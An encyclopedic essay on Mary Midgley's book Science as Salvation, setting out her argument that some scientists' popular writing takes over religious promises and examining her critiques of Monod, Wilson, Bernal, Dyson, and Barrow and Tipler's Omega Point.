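# Mary Midgley's Science as Salvation (1992): the argument that science writing has taken over religious promises

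## The lectures, the book and its main terms

*Science as Salvation* (1992), subtitled *A Modern Myth and its Meaning*, is a book by the British moral philosopher Mary Midgley (1919–2018) about the religious hopes that people attach to science. Midgley read classics and philosophy at Oxford, where Iris Murdoch was a fellow student, and taught at Newcastle University from 1962 to 1980. She did not publish her first book, *Beast and Man*, until 1978, and more than fifteen others followed. Her father was a clergyman. She was not a Christian, but according to the Gifford Lectures' biography, *Mary Midgley*, she held that "the religious attitude" is essential to human thriving.

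The book began as a series of Gifford Lectures that Midgley gave at the University of Edinburgh in the spring of 1990. Adam Gifford, a Scottish judge, left money in his will for public lectures at the four ancient Scottish universities on "natural theology in the widest sense of the term". Natural theology is the study of what reason and the observation of nature can tell people about God, without help from scripture. Lecturers have interpreted this broadly. The physicist Freeman Dyson, one of Midgley's chief targets, gave Gifford Lectures at Aberdeen in 1984–85. The Gifford Lectures' entry for Midgley's series uses her original title, *Science and Salvation*, and gives the academic session, 1989 to 1990, while library catalogues give only the year 1990. Routledge published the book in April 1992 and a paperback two years later.

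Midgley argues that some scientists, often in the last chapters of books for the general public, promise what religions used to promise: a meaning for life, a destiny for the species, an escape from the body and from death. They lend these promises the authority of science, though nothing in their science supports them. She believes nobody can think without some large imaginative picture of the world, so she does not conclude that scientists should stick to facts. She calls the attempt to purge science of such pictures minimalism, and argues that it has let them develop without scrutiny. In *The Idea of Salvation Through Science*, a 1992 article for the Dominican journal *New Blackfriars*, she grants that most scientists write nothing of the kind and that many deplore it. But those she quotes are respected in their profession, and some are very distinguished, so nobody can dismiss them as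 mere popularisers.

### Salvation, myth and faith

Salvation is rescue from a bad condition, such as meaninglessness or death, into a good and lasting one. Midgley opens the book by calling the idea of salvation through science "ancient and powerful" and "by no means nonsense". She says it was entirely natural for the seventeenth-century founders of modern science, who believed that nature was God's creation, that studying it was one way of celebrating his glory, and that the soul existed to do so. On those premises, a life spent in science had a place in the scheme of salvation. Since then God has moved into the background, but people go on using the old "conceptual maps" as if they needed little revision. They still conclude that science gives life its meaning, without the religious belief that once supported that conclusion.

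Midgley expects readers to find the word "salvation" alarmingly strong. She keeps it because, she argues, a system of thought as important as science now is must shape people's guiding myths as well as their tools, even if they know no science. Universities do not study this influence. Officially, academic work offers nobody salvation, and its journals do not expect readers "desperately seeking for the meaning of life".

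The title is partly serious. The biologist Edward O. Wilson, founder of sociobiology (the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution), offered the public what he called "the mythology of scientific materialism", kept strong by "blind hopes". Midgley finds three things mixed together in it and wants to keep only the first, wonder at the natural world, which she thinks entirely honourable and even "a serious part of our salvation". The other two are an absurd overestimate of what Wilson's own science, or any science, contributes to understanding that world, and a groundless hope of an ever-improving human future on earth.

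Midgley uses *myth* to mean a symbolic story or picture, true or false, that shapes how people see the world. Her standard example is evolution. In *Evolution as a Religion*, a paper in the journal *Zygon*, Midgley (1987) calls evolution "the creation myth of our age". She explains that she means it has "great symbolic power, which is independent of its truth", not that it is false. Any account of where human beings came from affects their idea of what they are, whether or not the account is correct.

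A myth expresses a world-picture, the general sense of how things fit together that people bring to particular facts. The *New Blackfriars* article argues briefly that nobody can do without a world-picture. Someone who says "this is carbon" is already relying on chemistry; particular statements need a framework of general concepts, the framework needs some wider vision, and the vision normally needs a myth to express it. The last steps are too quick, since a chemist's need for the periodic table does not show that she needs a story about humanity's place in the cosmos. Scientists' own writing gives the argument better support. In *Evolution as a Religion* (2003), a reissue of her 1985 book, Midgley says that the biochemist Jacques Monod rejoiced at getting rid of the religious drama and at once replaced it with another, in which man is the lonely hero of a meaningless universe.

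If myths can be true and people cannot avoid them, calling something "a modern myth" is not in itself a criticism. The fault must lie in how an author handles the myth and in the beliefs that accompany it. Midgley's model is Plato, who would add a myth at the end of an argument, tell his readers that it was a myth, and explain how it was meant to illuminate the reasoning. She calls beliefs without grounds superstitions rather than myths, and in the *New Blackfriars* article she applies the term to two that often pass for scientific: that future progress is inevitable, and that people are really the same as computer programs.

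Midgley uses *faith* to mean trust that goes beyond proof, and she thinks that science needs it. She reports that people who doubt that anyone will ever engineer superhuman beings usually hear that they lack faith in science, and that in the early days of the railways nobody believed in travel at more than twenty miles an hour. She replies that the locomotive builders George and Robert Stephenson did need faith, but had earned it, because they tested their work at every step and their backers could examine both the reasons and the men. She calls this "open-eyed" faith. The prophets of a purely imagined technology can offer no such grounds, so they ask for blind faith, which critics of religion have always complained about. Calling a project scientific does not show that it deserves open-eyed faith, because there is bad science just as there is bad history or bad law.

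In *Scientific Dreamers and Religious Speculation*, the theologian James Gustafson (1993) sees a related point as the main theme of the 1992 book. He says Midgley argues against people who think disbelief is always the safer course on large subjects. They overlook the many propositions they had accepted before they started disbelieving anything.

Midgley also uses *faith* for something larger. In her example from the Second World War, the army asked a recruit for his religion and he answered "Marxist-Leninist-Dialectical-Materialist". The sergeant, who could not spell it, put him down as Church of England. Midgley thinks the recruit's answer was sensible, because he had named the faith he lived by, his sense of having a place in an ordered whole greater than himself, whose aims could make sacrifice reasonable. Such a faith does not require God, since Taoism has none, and many religions have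 had no belief in an immortal soul. Golf is not a religion, even for someone who lives for it, because golfers have no system of thought to show that golf ought to come first. Marxists do have such a system, as do people who treat evolution as a guide to life, and she counts these as the two great secular faiths of her day.

*Scientism* is the view that science is the only real knowledge, or that it can settle questions of value and meaning. A clear example is Wilson's proposal to take ethics out of philosophers' hands for a while so that biologists could work on it. *Eschatology* is the theological term for a doctrine of how the world or the human story will end, and Gustafson applies it to Dyson's hopes for life in the far future. In the *Zygon* paper, Midgley speaks of prophecy instead. She says prophets may make predictions and hold up ideals, but they must support predictions with factual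 evidence and ideals with reasons for valuing them. In her view, writers in the tradition of H. G. Wells swap these kinds of support, presenting their chosen future as a duty because it is coming anyway, and as certain to come because it is good.

### The plan of the book

Midgley's *Science as Salvation* has nineteen chapters in 239 pages. Going by their titles, the first two ("Salvation and the Academics" and "Prophecies, Marxist and Anthropic") present the case to be explained. Chapters 3 to 6, which include "Minimalism does not Work" and "The Function of Faith", discuss the idea of science that she thinks has failed. The next six are largely historical. They cover the seventeenth century's attitude to nature ("Putting Nature in her Place") and what became of it once God was no longer part of the picture ("Unexpected Difficulties of Deicide"), and end with "Questions of Motivation". Chapters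 13 to 18 are mostly about the modern prophets, among them Dyson and the defenders of the anthropic principle, a family of claims that link the features of the universe to the existence of observers. The last chapter, "Conserving the Spirit", contains her own proposal.

The divisions are not strict. Monod, a twentieth-century writer, already appears on page 38, and the Marxist prophets appear in chapter 2. But the book generally moves towards the present. *Pork Pie in the Sky* (1992), an editorial in the journal *Philosophy*, notes this movement and takes the contents of scientists' "last chapters" as the theme of the whole book.

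### From Omega man to the Omega Point

Midgley had already applied the argument to biologists in *Evolution as a Religion* (1985). The *Zygon* paper is a shorter version, which she first gave in March 1985 at a conference of the Science and Religion Forum in Oxford. Her main example there is a book on the chemical origins of life by the molecular biologist William Day. She calls it sober and reputable until its last chapter, which is about the future. Day says that evolution is essentially a development of intelligence, and that humanity will therefore split into types with different mental powers. He expects a new species, "Omega man", to emerge from these types, stop breeding with ordinary people, and enter dimensions of time and space beyond their comprehension. Because the great steps in evolution have come at shorter and shorter intervals, Day thinks the next could conceivably take fewer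 than 10,000 years. Natural selection is too slow for that, so he concludes that "Man will make him."

Midgley finds the argument from shortening intervals amazingly thin. She thinks Day's confidence rests instead on an assumption, which shows when he writes of what must be so if evolution is to continue through humanity to "a next higher form". He assumes that there must be a next form, and when biology fails to provide one, he calls in engineers to produce it. Midgley asks whether they should aim for a super-Einstein, a super-Buddha, a super-Napoleon, or a compromise "designed by a committee". Nobody could draw up the specification without first deciding which human ideals matter most, and training in biochemistry does not qualify anyone to do that.

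Some of these objections are stronger than others. Those that depend on what was feasible in the 1980s, such as her remark that nobody can identify desirable genes, can be made obsolete by new techniques. She also doubts that the lesser could design the greater, asking whether a child could invent an adult. This fails as a general principle, because engineers build cranes far stronger than themselves, but it has some force for wisdom or goodness, where the designer's own faults may go into the design. The question about ideals does not depend on which techniques are available.

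Day was not eminent, but Midgley also cites Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. He too expected "major efforts to improve the nature of man himself" within ten thousand years, provided that "rabid anti-science fanatics" did not prevent it. When she complained to scientists about such passages, some told her that everyone knows first and last chapters are fluff for the general public and not meant seriously. She thought this made matters worse. If the fluff is there to sell books, it is dishonest, and the readers it is aimed at are the least able to discount it.

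Midgley traces the assumption of a next higher form to the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, not to Darwin. It pictures evolution as an escalator, rising from lifeless matter through plants and animals to humanity and inevitably onwards, and she calls this mistake "the Escalator Fallacy". The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer made the picture popular. He thought that one law, of increasing heterogeneity, governed everything, and a follower boasted that the theory ran "from gas to genius". Darwin's natural selection produces a bush that branches in all directions. Each branch is a response to particular surroundings, so the theory accounts equally well for creatures that grow more complex, stay as they are or lose abilities. No branch is the main line, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees that a trend such as growing intelligence will continue.

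The contrast is clearer in Darwin's theory than in his own views. O'Hear (2020), in *Evolution as a Religion*, a paper that borrows Midgley's title, criticises her attempt to clear Darwin of this sort of scientism and points to *The Descent of Man*. The *Origin of Species* also weakens her defence of him, because near its end Darwin wrote that bodily and mental endowments "will tend to progress towards perfection". Her case against Day still holds, because he needs a law of ascent and natural selection does not contain one, even if Darwin hoped for progress.

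In her 2002 introduction to the reissue of the earlier book, Midgley said she had written both books for one reason, to counter "quasi-scientific speculation", the prophetic and metaphysical passages that had suddenly begun to appear in scientific books. She still thought such schemes had nothing to do with any reputable theory of evolution, and called them "displacement activities", ways to avoid facing real difficulties.

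The two books differ chiefly in their targets. The first dealt with biologists, while the second, as Gustafson observes, includes them but concentrates more on physicists. In the *New Blackfriars* article, Midgley connects this change with the Big Bang, which "put the drama back into cosmology". Once the universe had a beginning and a history, writers could again use the word *evolution* for the whole of it, as Spencer had, and cosmologists could slip back into the language of purpose that Galileo had forbidden them. Day's escalator stopped at a superior species on this planet, but the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler extend it to the Omega Point, the final state of the universe, at which life controls all matter and has stored an infinite amount of information.

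## How science came to carry promises of salvation

Midgley explains such passages by their history. The founders of modern science gave the study of nature a religious purpose, which later scientists kept even after they dropped God. Scientists and philosophers then narrowed the official idea of science until it excluded questions of purpose. People still needed a picture of the world and their place in it, so myths grew up unexamined, and readers took them for science.

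### The old map without God

Carter, in *Unholy Alliances*, agrees with Midgley that Christianity helped to legitimise science in the seventeenth century. Religion also shaped the content of scientific theories. In *The Myths We Live By*, Midgley (2003) describes how Thomas Burnet argued in the 1680s that the earth must once have been a perfect sphere. He saw no "regular design" in its mountains and holes, so he concluded that Noah's flood, God's response to human sin, had shattered the original crust and left "a dirty little planet". Midgley says that while people believed God guaranteed the order of nature, they hardly distinguished between religious and scientific thinking about such questions.

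Midgley argues that the map survived after God moved into the background because large ideas do not vanish when someone declares them dead. They are habits of thought and feeling, and they "cannot die until the problems that arise within them have been resolved". Until then they change shape. Her example is the Christian soul, a visitor on earth whose true home was heaven. When secular Westerners stopped believing in such souls, she says, they came to see themselves as pure intellects, set above the physical world to understand and control it, though they could have concluded that they were rather gifted animals.

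Midgley finds the same survival in *The First Three Minutes*, the physicist Steven Weinberg's book on the Big Bang. Weinberg writes at the end that the universe seems pointless, but that the effort to understand it lifts human life "a little above the level of farce". He does not see this effort as honouring a creator, yet research still fills the role that worship filled for Boyle's generation. Midgley asks why research on black holes should be nobler than research on black beetles. She traces the special honour given to astronomy back to Plato's *Timaeus*, in which the stars and planets are divine beings. If she is right, this honour is older than Christianity, and the loss of Christian belief cannot fully explain it.

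### Nature as a woman

Chapters 7 and 8 of the 1992 book discuss another part of the inheritance, the habit of speaking of nature as a woman whom men must master. The title of chapter 8, "The Remarkable Masculine Birth of Time", alludes to an early work by Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and promoter of experimental science. In Bacon's work, an older man promises to bring a younger one Nature and all her children to be his slaves. *Pork Pie in the Sky* quotes the publisher's back cover, which describes the seventeenth-century scientist's fantasy of being "a sexual victor over a prostrate Mother Nature".

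Midgley takes such language seriously because she thinks people's images determine what they notice and what they ignore. This imagery presents the scientist as active and rational, and nature as something for him to use. In *The Myths We Live By* she finds a similar division in Enlightenment thought, which covertly identified the free, choosing individual with the male, and the neglected body and its feelings with the female. Speaking to Three Monkeys Online, she summed up the Enlightenment's view as "minds above matter", with matter as inert stuff for people to exploit. The imagery also affected ideas about who could do science. *Science as Salvation* quotes a doctor who wrote in *The Lancet* in 1870 that the power of scientific discovery raised the "Caucasian race" above all others, and that he knew of no women who had it.

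A reviewer in *The Critique of Science* (1995), an issue of the small electronic magazine The New World Reader, complains that parts of the book stray into Midgley's "pet areas", such as "a seemingly feminist attack on the male violence ...", but adds that she is not really trying to tear science down and deeply respects it.

The complaint is partly fair. The Latin word *natura* is feminine, and poets wrote of nature as a woman long before Bacon, so the image alone proves little. How the writers propose to treat her matters more, and Bacon's talk of slavery does suggest an ambition to dominate. But a writer could have that ambition without using the metaphor. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal wrote that the stars "cannot be allowed to continue in their own way", and he did not describe them as female. The passages are therefore better evidence that the writers wanted mastery over nature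 than that this wish came from ideas about the sexes. They still belong in the book, because they show that early science, which later admirers remember as sober fact-finding, already had a drama attached to it.

### How science shrank

In her *New Blackfriars* essay, Midgley concludes that the authority of science in what people call a scientific age is mainly moral. She reasons that the phrase "scientific age" cannot mean that everyone knows a lot of science, because most people do not, and that it must mean more than that technology is important, because technology does not conflict with religion. People associate science with three virtues: honesty in rejecting blind hopes, modesty in claiming no more knowledge than one has, and temperance in giving up enjoyable daydreams for a bleak but real world. T. H. Huxley, Bertrand Russell and Monod all preached these virtues as the special contribution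 of science.

Midgley admires them too. She objects that historians, musicians and religious people need them as much as scientists do, and that they are all negative, protecting against certain faults without telling anyone what to aim at. Scientists often sum them up as a principle of economy, which holds that an explanation should assume no more than it needs. But economy only works for someone who knows what the explanation is for. Otherwise, she says, it becomes an obsession, like a miser's saving.

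Minimalism applies this economy to science itself, leaving only established facts. Midgley blames followers of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a theory is scientific only if observations could refute it. These "Popperian barbers" reacted against the Marxist and Freudian polymaths of the 1930s by removing whatever connected science with other subjects or suggested a whole picture of the world. She says they were largely following Russell's logical atomism, which held that only particular things are real and only statements about them have meaning. On that view, one should not even talk about "the universe". She replies that this view is itself wildly ambitious metaphysics, and that Russell had failed to examine his own myth.

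Midgley carefully speaks of barbers, and the charge fits them better than it fits Popper himself. He thought science advanced by bold conjectures, and he credited metaphysical ideas such as atomism with helping it. But people do hold the minimalist view. In a letter to *Times Higher Education* objecting to an article by Midgley, Patrick Riley defines science as the testing of ideas about the real world by experiment and says that it "is no more than this."

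Someone could reasonably accept Riley's definition of science and look elsewhere for meaning, but people run into difficulty when they accept it and still expect science to guide their culture. Midgley says that a science defined so narrowly has "no outside hooks on it" and no "Foreign Ministry" to deal with other studies. It cannot even include the scientific attitude that people admire, so that attitude is left separate from science and becomes outdated. People who hold it are still fighting Huxley's Victorian battles with the Church when they ought to be asking who pays scientists and what for. Science also keeps its old reputation for restraint, so people do not expect to hear superstitions from scientists and tend not to recognise the ones they hear.

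### Monod's casino

The Gifford Lectures' summary of her series describes the result as a contradiction. Scientists say their job is to supply unbiased data, but also that physics or cosmology will eventually use such data to answer questions about the meaning of existence. Monod, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1965 for work on how cells control their genes, is Midgley's best example because he makes both claims in one book. The French edition sold more than 200,000 copies, according to The New York Review of Books. Its reviewer says Monod claims in the book that the example of science alone can cure a sickness of the soul in modern society.

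Monod starts from what Miles gives as the basic postulate of scientific method, that nature is objective, "a fact and not a plan". He calls any belief in a purpose running through nature "animism", and applies the label to both Aboriginal religion and Marxism. Animists based their morality on that supposed purpose, so science destroys its foundation, even though science itself doesn't judge values. Monod admits that even the search for knowledge depends on a value judgement, and he proposes to replace the old morality by adopting that judgement as an axiom. He calls the result the ethic of knowledge and considers it the only ethic compatible with the modern world.

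Midgley objects that Monod counts only science as knowledge, so the only value judgements left would be about whether scientific propositions are true. Her summary makes his ethic sound drier than it is. *Chance and Necessity* presents it as an ideal that transcends the individual and might satisfy "man's craving for something higher". At the end of the book, Monod writes that the "ancient covenant is in pieces", that man knows he is alone in an unfeeling universe, and that he must choose between "the kingdom above or the darkness below". These lines support Midgley's larger case better than her summary does, because Monod describes a lost condition and a way out of it, and takes much of his vocabulary from the Bible.

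The drama depends on the image of a casino. "Our number came up in the Monte Carlo game," Monod writes of the appearance of life and humanity. Gustafson reports that Midgley calls this a gross insult to casinos, which people deliberately design to produce a winner. Every result on a roulette wheel is equally improbable, and a number "comes up" only for somebody who has bet on it. In Monod's biology, mutations occur without regard to whether they will be useful. That biology includes no gambler and gives no reason to feel lucky or abandoned, so he could drop the image without changing the biology.

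Gustafson says that Midgley sees Monod as trapped between two roles, the puritan who reduces science to value-free fact-finding and the mythmaker who tells people what the universe is like as a whole. In the 1992 book, under the heading "The Conceptual Necessity of Drama", Midgley writes that thinkers like Monod, who believe they are exposing other people's habit of dramatising, "are only dealing in different dramas". She does not think they need more heroic efforts at impartiality, or machines without human weaknesses to do their thinking for them.

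### Waddington and Wilson

C. H. Waddington, a British biologist, attacked the narrowing of science in *The Scientific Attitude* (1941). In her essay, Midgley quotes his claim that "science by itself is able to provide mankind with a way of life", one that is harmonious and leaves reason free. She asks which science he means, since nobody practises "science" in general. Waddington counted Marxist and Freudian theory as science, along with almost any other modern ideas, including those behind the poetry and architecture of the 1930s. This breadth makes his claim easier to believe but much less informative about what biology or physics can offer. Midgley still has some sympathy for him because he tried to answer the large questions. She thinks others could have developed the discussion if scientists, encouraged by Popper, had not declared it all unscientific.

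Edward O. Wilson returned to Waddington's ambition a generation later. In *Sociobiology* (1975) he described the social sciences and humanities as the last branches of biology, not yet brought into modern evolutionary theory. Midgley says that academic anorexia had given way to bulimia. Her *Zygon* paper adds the forecast in his last chapter that around the end of the twenty-first century biology should be at its peak and "cognition will be translated into circuitry". He thought a "completely fair code of ethics" would have to wait for the new neurobiology. Midgley compares the confidence of such statements with the dogmatism that the biologist Julian Huxley had listed among the bad habits of religion.

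In *On Human Nature* (1978), Wilson went further and asked how to "divert the power of religion" into the service of science. He quotes God's questions to Job, such as whether he has gone down to the springs of the sea, and replies, "Yes, we do know and we have told." Midgley separates three parts in Wilson's myth, and all three appear here. The first is real wonder at the natural world, and the second is an overestimate of what science has explained. In the Bible the questions remind Job how small his knowledge is, but Wilson treats them as a list of research problems, most of them now solved. The third part, the hope of endless progress, rests on the "blind hopes" of his closing passage, which the first scientific virtue forbids.

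Midgley says in a note to the *Zygon* paper that Wilson had shown "considerable power to learn from controversy", and that his *Biophilia* (1984) accepted a lasting need for humanistic ways of thinking alongside the sciences. The 1992 essay quotes only his two earlier books, so it describes a position he had partly given up.

### Does looking like religion make a claim false?

A prediction can resemble a religious doctrine and still be true. Astronomers expect the sun to make the earth uninhabitable one day, and the resemblance to an apocalypse doesn't affect whether they are right. If Midgley argued only that scientists have started to sound like preachers, her argument would not refute any of their claims.

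In the *Zygon* paper, Midgley uses the resemblance mainly to accuse her opponents of inconsistency. Critics of religion say that it consoles people with wishful promises, and some think that eliminating religion is a main aim of science. "If the fungicide shares the vices of the fungus", she says, something has gone wrong. This is a fair objection to anyone who condemns wishful thinking in religion and then engages in it in the last chapter of their own book, but it does not apply to writers who make such promises without having criticised religion.

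Midgley also rejects a similar shortcut by Wilson, who thought science had won its contest with religion because sociobiology could explain religion but religion could not explain science. She answers that he assumed the content of religion was rubbish, and that people could explain away sociobiology the same way. Her objection also applies to her own history, because showing where the prophecies came from does not show that they are wrong.

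So her case has to rest on whether the prophets hide their myths or fail to argue for them. In *The Myths We Live By* Midgley says that there is "nothing disreputable about having ideals", provided people state them openly for discussion and do not pass them off as technical matters for experts. Her model among scientists is the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who recognised the religious elements in his own view of evolution, worried about its difficulties, and took neighbouring positions seriously.

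This is a good standard, but her targets fail it in different ways. Monod states his axiom openly but hides his drama by presenting it as what remains when the myths have gone. Wilson calls his story a mythology and says that it deliberately appeals to the emotions, so the complaint against him is that he gives no grounds for the hope it offers. Waddington argued at length, but he used "science" too loosely.

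Midgley's standard also isn't specific to religion, since an unargued forecast of house prices would fail it too. The likeness to religion is still a useful warning. People have strong motives to believe a story that gives them an important place in the universe, so they should check its evidence extra carefully. But a prophet who admits that he is speculating and then supplies calculations, as Freeman Dyson sometimes did, has met much of her standard, so she has to address his actual claims.

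### Does the history explain the prophecies?

The dates count against minimalism as a cause. Bernal published his prophecies in 1929 and Waddington his book in 1941. Popper's main work on scientific method appeared in German in 1934, and in English only in 1959. Midgley herself says the Popperians were reacting against the polymaths, so their narrowing of science cannot have produced the polymaths. She also writes that Wilson kept his vast speculative story "in spite of Popper". Minimalism may explain why scientists and philosophers left such stories unexamined, but not why anyone wrote them.

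At the end of the essay, Midgley offers a more psychological explanation. She says that when people in Western culture carry ascetic thinking too far, "orgies of spiritual self-indulgence" tend to follow. Monod fits this pattern well, since the asceticism and the indulgence appear in the same book, but Wilson does not, because he was never ascetic about the scope of biology.

Her account also needs to explain why a few scientists write prophecies when many others with the same training do not. Possible explanations include the wish to sell books and the "reckless appetite for power" that *Pork Pie in the Sky* says she emphasises more than once. A need for meaning also does not determine what will satisfy it, since it led Monod to a lonely universe and Wilson to a triumphal march. Studying scientists from cultures that never had a creator God would test the theory better than collecting more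 quotations from Europe and America.

The history is better at explaining the form of the prophecies and how readers received them. It shows why a biochemist would write about a broken covenant, why a biologist would answer God on behalf of Job, and why readers would expect a scientist to know what life is for.

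## The promise of life without bodies or death, and Midgley's case against it

Midgley focuses on four writers who expected mind to outgrow the human body and spread through space: J. D. Bernal, Freeman Dyson, John Barrow and Frank Tipler. Bernal wrote first, and *Pork Pie in the Sky* notes that the other three acknowledged his influence.

### Bernal's mechanical men

Bernal, a crystallographer and a Marxist, was in his twenties when he wrote his prophecy, *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He argued that a civilised worker's limbs are "mere parasites" because they use nine-tenths of the energy in his food while only his brain really counts. He proposed to keep the brain and replace everything else. A person would spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body, free to dance, write poetry and make love, and would then undergo surgery that Bernal compared to the chrysalis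 stage of an insect. Afterwards the brain would sit inside a short, rigid cylinder, bathed in fluid and fed by an artificial heart and lungs. The cylinder's eyes would look into an optical box that connected them to telescopes and microscopes, and its manipulators would resemble the limbs of a crustacean.

Such a brain might live for three hundred or even a thousand years. To get past that limit, Bernal proposes joining brains electrically. Members of this compound mind would still die, but they would first pass their memories and feelings on to the rest, so the whole could go on indefinitely. These beings would need little food or oxygen, so space would suit them better than a planet. Humanity might eventually become masses of atoms communicating by radiation, and perhaps finally turn into light.

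Bernal expected only scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, to become a new species. The others might stay on Earth in a "human zoo", managed so well that they never noticed. If there was not room for both, the new beings would have to "reduce the numbers of the others". Bernal called his account of the surgery a fable, but he gave the general scheme "about an even chance of occurring".

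### Dyson's calculation

Fifty years later, Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, used equations instead of a fable. He wanted eschatology to become "a respectable scientific discipline and not merely a branch of theology". He mainly asked whether life could last for ever on a finite store of energy in an open universe, one that never stops expanding.

Dyson first has to assume that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material. If the material matters, life needs warmth and liquid water, and it will end when the fuel runs out. He chooses structure as a working hypothesis because he is "a philosophical optimist". If he is right, life could move into something like the cloud of charged dust in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*.

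Dyson next assumes a scaling law, under which a copy of a creature that worked at half the temperature would live at half the speed and notice no difference. A creature at temperature θ uses energy at the rate m = kfQθ², where k and f are constants and Q is its complexity, the amount of information it must process in one moment of consciousness. He puts Q at 10²³ bits for a human being and 10³³ for the whole species. Halving the temperature cuts the power to a quarter and the rate of thought to a half, so each thought uses half as much energy.

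Cooling alone does not work, because life must also get rid of its waste heat. As a body cools, the most heat it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than the heat it produces, so below a certain temperature it could no longer cool itself. Dyson's solution is for life to hibernate for longer and longer periods while its radiators keep running. In his example, the temperature and the fraction of time awake both fall as time to the power −3/8. The total amount of thought then grows without limit, as the fourth root of time, while the rate of energy use falls as time to the power −9/8, fast enough for the total energy used to stay finite. When the universe was ten thousand times its present age, life would run at about a thirtieth of its present temperature and be awake about a thirtieth of the time, and its total amount of thought would have grown only tenfold.

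A society as complex as present humanity could live forever in this way on 6 × 10³⁷ ergs. Dyson says the sun radiates this much in eight hours, though dividing by the sun's output gives between four and five. He also wanted these descendants to remember their origins, and thought immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory". A digital memory made from a fixed number of atoms must eventually fill up, so he suggested an analog one, such as the angle between two stars, measured ever more finely.

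Midgley describes this as a way of "dodging the second law of thermodynamics" by turning people into programs that run on cosmic dust. She supposes that, when awake, they can do mathematics and talk quietly about it. Her joke about how dull such a life would be is fair, but Dyson does not dodge the second law. His creatures keep producing entropy without limit, and each unit of entropy takes less energy because they produce it at lower and lower temperatures.

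### The anthropic principle

Barrow and Tipler's *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) begins from a much more modest idea. The weak anthropic principle holds that observers can only find themselves in a universe that allows observers to exist. Hallberg (1988), in *Barrow and Tipler's Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, uses it to explain why the universe is so old. Living things need heavy elements, which stars make and scatter when they explode, and this takes billions of years. Any observer will therefore find a universe that is old and, because it has been expanding all that time, large.

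The strong anthropic principle is the claim that the universe must have properties that allow life to develop at some stage. The physicist John Wheeler argued for it from quantum mechanics, in which a particle has no single definite state until an observation fixes one. Perhaps, then, only a universe that produces observers can be fully real. Barrow and Tipler's final principle is the further claim that intelligent life, once it has appeared, will never die out.

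Hallberg counts at least nine steps from there to the Omega Point, all of them controversial or uncertain when he wrote. The argument assumes that self-reproducing machines count as life and will colonise the galaxy in about 300 million years, that a machine that can pass for human in conversation counts as conscious, and that an interstellar probe that would have cost at least 30 billion dollars in the 1980s will cost no more than a used car 800 years later. The universe must also stop expanding and collapse. An uneven collapse would supply more and more energy, so Barrow and Tipler's descendants could think faster and faster and fit endless experience into the finite time left, whereas Dyson's live for ever by slowing down.

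### All-powerful, everywhere and all-knowing

The last paragraph of Barrow and Tipler's book, which Midgley quotes, describes the instant of the Omega Point and closes with the words "And this is the end". At that instant, life "will have gained control of all matter and forces" in every universe that could logically exist, and will have spread into every region of all those universes. It "will have stored an infinite amount of information", including everything that it is logically possible to know. Barrow and Tipler add in a footnote that a modern theologian "might wish to say" that life at the Omega Point is omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient.

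Midgley concentrates on the information. She says, following Aristotle, that "storage is for use", so it cannot be the aim of anything, "let alone everything". A full granary is good because people are going to eat the grain. Barrow and Tipler say how full the cosmic store will be, but she complains that they never explain why filling it would be good.

The scheme's defenders could answer that the information is in use, because life near the end is thinking harder than ever, and Aristotle did regard contemplation as worth doing for its own sake. But this answer changes the aim from storing facts to understanding them, and physics cannot settle why anyone should want to understand everything, down to the position of each grain of dust. Midgley's objection therefore shows that the scheme has no stated purpose, but not that nobody could supply one.

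The philosopher Graham Oppy found a different fault in the theology. In *Colonising the Galaxies*, written around 1999, he examines *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler's later book on the same theory. The Omega Point in Tipler's mathematics is an ideal boundary that lies just outside space and time. Oppy says that even if life's knowledge grew without limit as the universe approached this boundary, it would not follow that anything at the boundary has infinite knowledge. He also objects that the God of traditional theology is a person, which a point cannot be.

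### Could it happen?

Midgley's own objections about feasibility are mostly biological. *Pork Pie in the Sky* quotes her remark that the skeleton of a mammal makes flying pigs impossible, so a biologist who proposed to engineer them would first have to explain how to get round this. She demands the same of Dyson, who offers to adapt human beings for outdoor life on Mars. She is right that the explaining falls to Dyson, but the comparison is imperfect because he means to change the body that sets the limits. Bernal saw a deeper problem, which was that the mind evolved together with the body, and changes to one might have effects on the other that could "wreck the whole organism". He expected people to make the changes without waiting to find out.

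She raised a social difficulty in her half of *Cosmic Escapism* (1995), a Times Higher Education review of Marshall Savage's book on his plan for colonising the galaxy. The geophysicist Ivan Tolstoy wrote the first half, on the science. Midgley argued that only beings far more docile and cooperative than humans, perhaps intelligent social insects, could carry out the plan. Such beings would probably not have to leave Earth, since they could save it by cooperating. This is a better argument than the one about pigs, and it also applies to Bernal, who needed a docile majority to leave the scientists alone.

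The worst damage came from astronomy in 1998, six years after her book, when observations of distant supernovae indicated that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Barrow and Tipler needed the expansion to stop and reverse, and according to Hallberg they had conceded that a runaway universe would rule out their final principle. In early 1999 Oppy noted that the new evidence, if the consensus was correct, refuted Tipler's theory "on straightforwardly empirical grounds". He added that even in a collapsing universe, the heat near the end would tear protons and neutrons apart, and it is hard to see what could then store a memory.

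Dyson's scheme assumed a universe that keeps expanding, but acceleration hurts it too. Krauss and Starkman explain in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999) that if the energy of empty space drives the acceleration at a constant strength, space contains a faint background radiation whose temperature never falls. Life cannot run colder than this radiation without using energy for refrigeration. In Dyson's equations, the energy a conscious moment requires is proportional to temperature, so a minimum temperature sets a minimum energy per moment, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of moments. Dyson had also calculated that the sky would always be just filled with galaxies, but Krauss and Starkman find that everything outside our local supercluster will be undetectable in a little over two trillion years.

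Krauss and Starkman argue that hibernation would fail in any universe that expands for ever. A sleeping civilisation would need an alarm clock, which would use energy and must eventually break, with no one awake to repair it. They also argue that a finite system has only a finite number of states, so its thoughts would eventually repeat.

Dyson was delighted to have critics. In *Life in the Universe*, a talk summary on a NASA site, he says that he and his critics had spent six months trying to prove each other wrong and that neither side would concede. He thought they had treated life as digital, while he considered it analog, and he argued that analog life could survive conditions that would kill digital life. This may answer the argument about a finite number of states. It is harder to see how it answers the argument about a lowest temperature, because in his own equations that temperature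 sets a minimum amount of energy for each moment of life.

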